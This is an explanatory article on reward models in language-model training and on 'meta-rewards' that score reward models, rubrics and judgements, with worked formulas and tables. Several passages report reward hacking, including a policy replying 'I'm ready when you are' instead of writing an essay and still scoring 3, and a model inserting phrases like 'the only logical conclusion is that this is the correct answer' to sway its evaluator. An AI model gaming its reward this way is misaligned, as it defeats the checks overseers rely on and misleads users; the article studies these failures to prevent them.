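# Meta-reward: scoring the reward model instead of the policy

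## Rewards, policies and reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the action, and changes to score higher in future. Researchers long used the method mostly for games and control problems. Since the release of ChatGPT, it has also become a standard late stage in training language models, which first learn to predict text from the web and then learn to give answers that people find useful.

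The policy is the system under training, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose what to do in a given situation. The reward function turns behaviour into a number. An engineer can write it by hand, or a neural network can learn it from data.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat turns the heater on or off, and it earns a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if it is not. At first it switches at random. Suppose one run takes the room through 65, 67, 69, 71 and 70 degrees: the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, a total of 3. Another run leaves the heater on, the last reading is 73, and the total is 2. Training makes the choices from the better run more likely, and after many runs the thermostat tends to settle on something sensible, such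 as heating whenever the room is below 70. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs.

For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt $x$ and the action is usually the whole answer $y$. The model receives one reward for the complete answer, so the sum has only one term, $r(x, y)$. The thermostat's designer can write $r$ in one line, but nobody has a one-line rule for what makes an answer good.

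### Why people train reward models

Hand-written rewards can go wrong even when the goal is simple. In the computer game Coast Runners, the goal is to finish a boat race, and engineers gave a learning agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. DeepMind (2020) recounts this example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

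Text is much harder to score than a boat race. Early attempts counted how many words an output shared with a text that a person had written for the same task. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how this led models to produce clumsy, unidiomatic language that maximised the overlap. A program can compare a sum with the known result or run code against tests, but it can't check summaries, advice or essays this way.

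People can say which of two summaries they prefer, but not often enough to reward every summary a policy produces in training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts. According to a companion post, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors supplied the human judgements, while the reinforcement learning ran for a million episodes, each with one new summary that needed a reward. The researchers therefore had the contractors compare pairs of summaries, and used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which summary a person would pick, to score the million new summaries. In human evaluations, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained this way beat one with 12 billion that had only learned to imitate human-written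 summaries.

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p$, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. With $p = e^{r}$, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

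In one of the Reddit posts, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics for the first time, and mentions in passing that he lives in San Jose. In summary A, the writer wants to do gymnastics but is 28, and asks whether it is too late. In summary B, a 28-year-old would like to try gymnastics for the first time, and asks whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose". Suppose a reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$, a prediction that about 82 people in 100 would choose A.

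Training compares such predictions with what people chose. The penalty for each comparison is $-\ln P$ of the actual choice, which here is 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over all comparisons. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same penalty as 2.0 and 0.5. A single score therefore means little by itself, and comparisons within one prompt do not determine how its scores relate to those for another prompt.

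The formula also treats disagreement between people as noise around one true score, which is a strong assumption for matters of taste. The reward model also learns the raters' habits. OpenAI's contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policy drifted to the longest length the set-up allowed. Raters preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% with length held equal.

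### Discriminative and generative reward models, and rubrics

A discriminative reward model outputs only a number. To build one, engineers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a score. For the gymnastics post, the scores are 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. We can't tell from these scores whether B scored lower because of the slip about San Jose or because of some irrelevant feature of its wording.

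A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or picks the better answer. Given the same post and the same two summaries, it might write that both mention the man's age and the sport, but that B links his worry to the city he lives in while the post links it to his age, so A is better. The whole output is a judgement, and its final choice is the verdict. Lambert reprints an influential set of instructions that tell such a model to compare the two answers, explain briefly, ignore their order and length, and end with A, B or a tie. Some designs leave out the reasoning. *GRAM* (2025) describes one in which a language model receives both answers and predicts the label of the better one, and the probability of that label is the reward.

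*DUAL RM* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits discriminative models with fast, precise scoring and generative ones with deeper reasoning, which can be extended with more computation at the time of judging. Generative models also depend more on the model they are trained from. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human comparisons, reports that training one from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter chat model failed, and that training succeeded only with a model that already reasoned before answering. People can inspect the written reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee quality. With two answers to choose from, a judgement based on worthless reasoning still reaches the right verdict about half the time.

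Neither kind of model has to work from a general idea of "better". A rubric is a written criterion, or a list of criteria, by which a person or a model grades answers. Some researchers, Liang and colleagues among them, use the word for a single criterion, such as factual precision. Here is a made-up rubric for the gymnastics post, with the points each summary would earn:

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
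|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the writer worries about being too old at 28 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says that he would be a beginner | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives a reason for the worry that the post does not give | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | 5 | 1 |

The rubric breaks one vague question into several that are close to checkable, and it records where each summary lost points. That makes reinforcement learning possible on tasks without a known right answer. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten-item rubric ranges from a hard rule that there be exactly five distinct artefacts to a looser principle about language that stimulates curiosity. A language model usually writes a new rubric for each prompt. Under one set of instructions for science questions, also in Lambert, the model must write 7 to 20 items, with weights up to 5 and small negative weights for common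 mistakes.

The result then depends a good deal on the list of criteria and their weights. Swapping the first two weights in the table makes summary B win by 4 points to 2, although neither summary has changed and the grader has applied every criterion correctly.

### How scores change the policy: PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms are common in work on language models. The first two rely on the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than expected.

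In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network estimates how much reward to expect at each token (a word or piece of a word). The advantage is the reward minus that estimate. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and it stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the intended direction.

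Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the extra network. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group supplies its own yardstick. If the answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Take four answers to a mathematics problem, one right (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1; a rare success gets a bigger push. If all four answers earn the same reward, every one of them sits at the mean and the rewards give the policy nothing to learn from. Adding a constant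 to all four rewards changes nothing either, which suits Bradley–Terry scores, since they have no fixed zero.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It takes stored pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both shifts against a frozen copy of the starting model. This is equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy and $\beta$ is a constant. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) therefore describes DPO as containing an implicit reward model.

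PPO, GRPO and DPO all normally keep the policy close to the starting model. PPO and GRPO do this with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. DPO does it with the constant $\beta$.

### Reward hacking

The brake is needed because a policy under training finds the errors in its reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward function instead of doing the task well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way for language models that run code and use other software. The boat in Coast Runners exploited a hand-written rule. Errors in a learned reward are harder to foresee because nobody has written the rule down.

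In OpenAI's summarisation project, researchers trained several policies against the same reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked human raters to judge the summaries. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries, but beyond some point further optimisation made them worse. The best summaries had a predicted reward at about the level of the top 1% of human-written ones. One summary from this experiment, of a post about gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It goes on to claim damage to the man's academic progress, though the post mentions neither logistics nor studies, and ends with a vulgar demand for a change of policy.

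OpenAI attributes this to the reward model having learned from a small number of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries. It worked well on similar summaries, but a reward model tends to lose accuracy as training moves the policy's answers away from the kind it learned from. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, but that measure no longer matches the goal. Scoring answers to new prompts with the same reward model would therefore not expose the problem, and human raters were needed to detect it.

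Stronger penalties and averaging scores from several reward models reduce the damage. Lambert doubts that anything can eliminate it while the reward is a learned stand-in for what people want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly calls it a structural consequence of optimising a stand-in with a capable model.

A milder, related problem appeared in OpenAI's public products. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The signal favoured answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, and the pattern spread to conversations where no one had chosen that personality. The reward favoured something nobody had meant to reward, and training amplified it. OpenAI does not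 call this reward hacking, and on a strict reading the definition does not cover it, because an answer that mentions a goblin may still be useful. OpenAI removed the signal from training, but GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool.

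## What makes a signal a meta-reward

To find the source of the goblins, OpenAI had to examine a reward signal as well as the answers. Its audit produced a figure for the signal, 76.2%, and the company then removed the signal from training. People did that check once, after the damage was done, whereas a meta-reward makes this kind of check part of the method.

The term covers a score that meets two conditions:

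1. The thing it scores is a reward function, a rubric or a judgement.
2. Somebody, or some training procedure, uses the score to change that same thing or to choose it over alternatives.

A judgement is text that has already been written, so training can only make the model that wrote it more or less likely to write similar text. Much work with "meta" in its title fails one of these conditions, and some work meets both under another name.

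### Two functions and what each one trains

An ordinary reward takes a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number, $r(x, y)$. A meta-reward for a judgement also takes the judgement $j$, so it has the form $m(x, y, j)$. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) makes the same distinction between a judge, which reads the prompt and the answers, and a meta-judge, which also reads the judge's evaluation.

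The two numbers also train different things. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$, which writes answers, and $\phi$ for those of the reward model $\rho_\phi$, which writes judgements. Training then has two goals:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{j \sim \rho_\phi}\big[m(x, y, j)\big].$$

The reward moves $\theta$, and the meta-reward moves $\phi$.

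Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, train a theorem-proving system with both signals. A proof generator earns the score that a verifier gives its proof: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier earns

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout of the judgement. $R_{\text{score}}$ is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is a mathematician's score. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is a meta-verifier's rating of whether the errors listed in the verifier's analysis exist and justify the verdict. If the verifier gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0 but bases it on an error that isn't there, $R_{\text{score}}$ is still 1, but the verifier's total reward is 0 if $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.

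Swapping the two signals would spoil both kinds of training, because a reward model trained on $r$ would learn to give high scores, and a policy trained on $m$ would learn to write answers that are easy to grade, such as blank ones.

### Four cases

*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park et al., 2025) reports a case from its training runs, in which a small language model was learning to write essays and a larger model scored them from 0 to 5. When given a prompt for an essay arguing that the US Drug Enforcement Agency does more harm than good, the small model replied, "I'm ready when you are. Please provide the essay instruction," and the larger model gave this reply a 3.

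That answer deserved 0. The table compares it with three made-up cases. The meta-reward here is 1 minus the gap between the mark given and the mark deserved, where the gap is a fraction of the five-point scale. $R_{\text{score}}$ uses the same idea.

| Case | Mark deserved | Mark given (the reward) | Meta-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good essay, graded rightly | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Good essay, graded wrongly | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
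| No essay, graded rightly | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| No essay, graded wrongly (the real case) | 0 | 3 | 0.4 |

When the judge gives the missing essay a 0, the policy gets no reward and the judge gets the full meta-reward. The reward depends only on the mark given, while the meta-reward depends on how far that mark is from the right one. In the real case, the two signals also have opposite effects in training. If the policy's other attempts tend to score below the dodge's 3, training the policy on the reward makes the dodge more common, whereas training the judge on the meta-reward would make such marks rarer.

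Most of the difficulty with meta-rewards is determining what score the reward model should have given. This is trivial when a requested essay is missing, but for a long proof or a piece of medical advice, it may be as hard as the reward model's own task.

The table also counts a judgement as right whenever its verdict is right, even if its reasoning is wrong. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but gives the sympathetic reply's bullet points as the reason. A meta-reward that scores only the verdict gives that judgement full marks, while one that also scores the reasoning can give it zero.

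### When one model is both policy and judge

When one network is both the policy and the reward model, the parameters a signal updates don't show whether it is a meta-reward. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses "meta-rewards" for scores given to judgements. Its single model answers prompts, judges its answers, and then compares pairs of its own judgements, so $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the same parameters. The signals still differ in the text they make more likely, because scores for answers are used to build pairs of answers for DPO, while comparisons of judgements are used to build pairs of judgements.

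Shao and colleagues go a step further and put both signals into one reward. They have the proof generator follow each proof with an assessment of it, in the same format as a verifier's. If the format is in order, the generator earns

$$0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z,$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ multiplies two things: how close the generator's score for its own proof comes to the verifier's, and a meta-verification score for the written assessment. Assume that an accurate assessment gets full marks for its reasoning. A correct proof that the generator rates as correct then earns 1.00, and a correct proof that it rates as worthless earns 0.76. A flawed proof earns 0.24 if the generator rates it 0, and nothing if the generator rates it perfect.

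The $R_Z$ part is a meta-reward inside a policy's reward, because it scores a judgement and trains the model that wrote that judgement. This is true even though the same model also wrote the proof.

### Whole functions, rubrics and single judgements

Researchers can score a whole reward function by looking at its behaviour over many answers, or by training a policy on it and seeing how the policy turns out. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained on reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion. A copy of a reward model saved partway through its own training sometimes worked better than a later one. Picking the earlier copy for that reason uses a meta-reward, though only to select a reward model, not to train one. Scoring this way takes a lot of compute, since each score requires a training run, and the score doesn't show which judgements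 were at fault.

A rubric allows a quicker test. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, have a model write two answers to the same question. It writes one honestly, without seeing the rubric. The other must satisfy as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The score for the rubric is the useless answer's lead,

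$$\Delta = s(y_{\text{exploit}}) - s(y_{\text{honest}}),$$

and lower is better. Say the useless answer gets 0.7 under the rubric and the honest one 0.5, so $\Delta$ is 0.2. The model then revises the rubric, and a fresh attempt to game it gets only 0.4 against 0.5, which brings $\Delta$ down to −0.1. The revision stays, because the rule is to keep one only if $\Delta$ falls. It still falls short of the margin of 0.20 that Dai and colleagues want for the honest answer, so the rubric goes through one more round of repair. The judge's parameters stay fixed throughout.

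*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* uses a simpler score. A model that writes rubrics earns 1 if its criteria lead a frozen judge to rank a pair of answers correctly, and 0 otherwise.

A single judgement is the smallest thing a meta-reward can score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network to score a judgement from the question, the two answers and the written critique. This is $m(x, y, j)$, where $y$ is a pair of answers instead of a single answer.

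A good score at one of these levels doesn't guarantee a good score at another. If the gymnastics rubric's weights were swapped, the rubric would deserve a low score, but a judgement that applied it correctly would deserve a high one. The meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is told to decide which of two judgements is more accurate according to the rubric, so it wouldn't catch a mistake in the rubric itself. High judgement scores don't guarantee a good reward model either. Their average over a test set is the reward model's accuracy, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* cites several earlier studies in which that accuracy was a poor guide to how well the reward model trains a policy.

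### A broad reading and a narrow one

Liang and colleagues give two definitions in one sentence, the first much broader than the second. They define meta-reward modelling as the construction of "a higher-level signal for evaluating and optimizing a GenRM" (generative reward model), and the meta-reward itself as "the practical impact of a reward signal on policy responses".

Broadly defined, a meta-reward is any objective that trains a reward model. This includes the Bradley–Terry penalty, which scores the reward model's prediction rather than the quality of the answers. It also includes the reward of 1 or 0 that a generative reward model often receives depending on whether it matches a human label. By this definition, researchers have used meta-rewards for as long as they have trained reward models, so the new term adds little.

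On the narrow reading, a signal is a meta-reward only if it measures a judgement's effect on answers. In the method of Liang and colleagues, a judgement scores well if revising the answers along its lines improves them, as estimated by a discriminative reward model. The narrow reading captures what is distinctive in their work, but it excludes the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* and the meta-verifier for proofs, since neither score depends on whether any answer improved. It is hard to defend a definition of meta-reward that excludes a method called "meta-rewarding". Liang and colleagues don't follow the narrow reading strictly in training either, because their GRPO reward combines the effect on answers with a bonus for matching the human label.

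The two conditions at the start of this section define meta-reward broadly, for a practical reason. Scores range from a 1-or-0 label match, through partial credit for near misses, to credit for finding the right errors, and any cut-off along that range would be arbitrary. The drawback is that readers learn little about a method from the term "meta-reward" unless they also know what the score is based on. Liang and colleagues object to plain label matching because it gives a lucky verdict the same score as a well-reasoned one, and that objection holds under a broad or a narrow definition.

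The paper also separates the meta-reward, which is a number, from a meta-verifier, which is a trained model that produces it. This distinction is useful because a label or a formula can supply a meta-reward without another model. However, the paper blurs the distinction in its results tables by labelling the discriminative reward model a meta-verifier.

### Meta-questions that reward the policy

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, present a method, RLME for short, whose name suggests a meta-reward. It produces an ordinary one. A "meta-question" in their sense is a question that fits every problem in a dataset, such as "Is the answer correct?", as opposed to "Is the answer 5?". One or more evaluator models read the problem $x$, the answer $y$ and each meta-question. The method records the probability $p_{j,k}$ that evaluator $j$ gives the desired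 reply to question $k$, for instance "Yes", and computes

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{j} v_j \sum_{k} w_k \log p_{j,k}.$$

The weights $v_j$ for the evaluators and $w_k$ for the questions are constants that people choose in advance.

With one evaluator, one question and weights of 1, three answers whose probabilities of "Yes" are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get rewards of −0.11, −0.69 and −2.30. RLME subtracts the group's mean, −1.03, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so the advantages are +0.93, +0.34 and −1.27. The policy then shifts towards the answers that the evaluator is more likely to call correct.

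The formula takes the same inputs as an ordinary reward, and its output trains the model that wrote the answer, so nothing here scores the evaluator. In a variant with "live" self-evaluation, the policy also serves as the evaluator with its current parameters, so every update changes both. Even then, the training doesn't check whether the evaluations were any good, so they could improve or get worse as a by-product. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a live evaluator and a frozen copy.

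Their experiments suggest what can happen without a meta-reward. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 4-billion-parameter model went from about 30% correct to over 90%, staying close to a version trained on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started using phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the evaluator tended to rate those answers as correct. Averaging over four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't stop the collapse.

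Showing the evaluator the true answer to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it 1% lowered accuracy only slightly. This remedy isn't a meta-reward either, because it makes some rewards accurate without scoring the evaluator. It's also unclear whether 1% would work as well for problems without a single right answer.

*Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* uses "meta-evaluation" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean evaluating and improving the evaluator. Several agents that share one model propose answers, criticise one another's answers and revise their own. A critique earns a "diagnostic reward" if it helps another agent improve its answer. This reward meets both conditions for a meta-reward. Gehrmann uses "meta-evaluation" to mean testing how well metrics and reward models work, whether or not anyone trains them on the result.

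### Benchmark scores and rewritten rubrics

A benchmark for reward models scores each one, typically by how often it prefers the answer that people preferred. The score becomes a meta-reward when an engineer uses it to choose which reward model to train a policy on. A score that is only reported changes nothing, so it isn't a meta-reward. Since the score is the same in both cases, a meta-reward can't be defined only by how it is computed.

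A score can be a meta-reward even when it isn't used for training. In their survey, Silva and colleagues describe a set-up in which several language models score each judgement and the system discards judgements that score below a threshold. These scores count as meta-rewards because they select judgements. The survey also covers meta-judges that read a pool of judgements and write a new one. These give no score, so their output is another judgement rather than a meta-reward.

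The "meta reward model" of Kim and colleagues gives no score either. At regular intervals, it reads samples of essays and their marks, comments on the marking, and returns a rewritten rubric. After the missing essay, its comments gave 0 as the right mark, and its proposed rubric made length a criterion. It has the right target, the rubric, but the new rubric replaces the old one without a score to determine whether it is better. Dai and colleagues compare $\Delta$ before and after each rewrite, which could expose a change for the worse. Someone who wants "meta-reward" to cover all feedback on a reward could reasonably include the rewriting model, but under the two conditions it is an editor rather than a meta-reward.

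### Other meanings of "meta"

In machine learning, "meta" often refers to meta-learning, or learning to learn, which means training a model so that it can adapt to a new task from a few examples. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use the word this way in Meta Reward Modeling, a method for fitting reward models to individual people. The reward for user $i$ is a weighted sum,

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{k} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x, y),$$

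where the $\phi_k$ are base reward functions that all users share and the $w_{i,k}$ are that user's own weights.

In a simple example, two base functions start with weights of 0.5 each, one favouring short answers and the other warm ones. A user in the training data picks the shorter answer in a few comparisons, and a few steps of training move that user's weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The method then tests the new weights on further comparisons by the same user and uses the errors to adjust the starting weights and the base functions, so that adaptation works better for the next person. Users whom the model fits badly count for more in this adjustment. On datasets of personal preferences, the method did better than the alternatives Cai and colleagues tried.

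The inner loop of this method trains a reward model, not a policy, and the outer loop uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss to measure how well that model agrees with people's choices. The method resembles scoring a reward function by its results only in having an inner loop that adapts and an outer loop that corrects. Under the broad reading, it therefore counts as meta-reward on the same basis as the training of any other reward model. The "meta" in its name refers to the adaptation, not to scoring judgements.

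At least three different methods share the name "MetaRM". *MetaRM* (2024) uses meta-learning to keep a reward model able to tell answers apart as the policy's output shifts. Wang and colleagues' MetaRM is a network that learns from human critiques to score judgements. Lai and colleagues' MetaRM is a model that gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a judgement's reasoning matches a reference.

Even papers that use the term "meta-reward" may mean something else by it. *Meta-Thinking in LLMs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, uses it for the combination of an external reward to the policy, such as human preference, and an internal one, such as a reward for catching contradictions in the policy's own reasoning. That combination scores the policy's behaviour and trains the policy, so it is an ordinary reward. *EnGRICH* (2026) has a component named MetaCritic that scores the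 critiques of a generative reward model and so helps to train it. That score meets both conditions for a meta-reward, but the paper calls it a "process reward".

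## What makes a reward model good, and why its quality falls during training

The designer of a meta-reward has to decide what makes a reward good. A single judgement may only need to reach the right verdict. A whole reward model can be good in at least four ways: it can rank answers correctly, come close to a true reward, spread its scores widely enough for a policy to learn from them, and stay reliable when a policy optimises against it. In practice, a reward model can have some of these qualities without the others, so a meta-reward that measures only one can favour a reward model that is poor in the rest.

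### Ranking answers correctly

Most benchmarks score a reward model by its accuracy in ranking answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, the most widely used of these benchmarks. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models on the older benchmark score 20 points or more lower on the new one. They do especially badly at checking whether an answer follows exact instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". The model with the best average, 84%, gets only 66% of those cases right.

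One part of RewardBench 2 checks both that a reward model ranks right answers above wrong ones and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among the right ones. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A reward model that gives red 5, green 1 and brown 0 ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but a policy trained on these scores would gain much more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green.

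### Distance from a true reward

In games and simulated robotics, researchers often have a true reward function and can compare a learned one with it directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because functions with very different values can lead to the same policies. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

Reward shaping is a less obvious change that is also harmless. An engineer gives every situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Take a robot in a five-metre corridor, let the potential be its distance from the start, and ignore discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The robot gains 1 point for each metre forward and loses 1 for each metre back. If it reaches the far end, it collects 5 extra points whether it went straight there or wandered, so the bonus can guide learning without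 changing which route is best. A shaping bonus adds up to zero over a full circle, whereas the green blocks in Coast Runners gave points again on every lap.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats two reward functions as equivalent if one equals the other times a positive number, plus shaping. Equivalent functions have the same best policies in every environment. For a language model that receives one reward per answer, shaping adds a constant for each prompt, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined anyway.

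Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores these harmless differences. It first removes any shaping by replacing $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for randomly drawn situations and actions. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, then $R(s,a,s')$ falls and $-R(s,A,S')$ rises by the same amount, so the two cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen collection of moves, and turns it into a distance,

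$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for exact opposites. Mathematicians call this a pseudometric because, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, it can be zero for two functions that are not identical.

The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how it behaves, which costs much more and can miss errors. Suppose the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A trained policy goes to A and appears perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst outcome. EPIC compares the functions over all the chosen moves and can detect the swap. Gleave and colleagues also prove that following the best policy for the wrong reward loses a return of at most

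$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward, and $K$ is large if the chosen moves under-represent those that the best policies make.

They tested the distance in a maze where a simulated point has to get around a wall. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on three collections of moves, and the true return of a policy trained on that reward (closer to zero is better).

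| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

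For the three learned rewards, a larger distance goes with a worse policy. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random moves seldom reach that spot and an expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage's distance is small on data collected from either. However, a policy trained on Mirage does find the spot.

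Spreading the test moves widely also causes problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC then evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is "sound". Roughly, this means a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake in the environment. The bound above still holds, but large rewards on moves that can never happen may make it too loose to rule anything out.

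The greatest obstacle for language models is the lack of a true reward to measure the distance from. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a ranking of policies instead. The method starts with pairs of recorded runs, one preferred and one rejected, and trains a first policy to imitate the rejected runs. It uses the preferred runs to estimate how valuable each action would be to an expert, then shifts the policy towards the valuable actions in small steps, each of which provably improves it if the estimates are exact. This produces a series of policies ordered from worst to best. The candidate reward scores sample runs from every policy, and its grade is the rank correlation between the order its scores give and the order of the series.

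The method did better than existing measures on grid mazes and continuous control. It assumes that all the preferred runs come from one expert who acts optimally under the true reward. This assumption is hard to accept for text comparisons, where the preferred answer is often just the less bad of the two.

### Spreading the scores

A policy can only learn from differences between the answers it actually writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by the reward variance,

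$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward on that prompt.

In the made-up case below, A is the best of four answers and D is the worst. Both reward models rank all four correctly and use the full range from 0 to 1.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
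| A | 20% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40% | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| C | 40% | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| D | never | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Reward variance | | 0.066 | 0.00006 |

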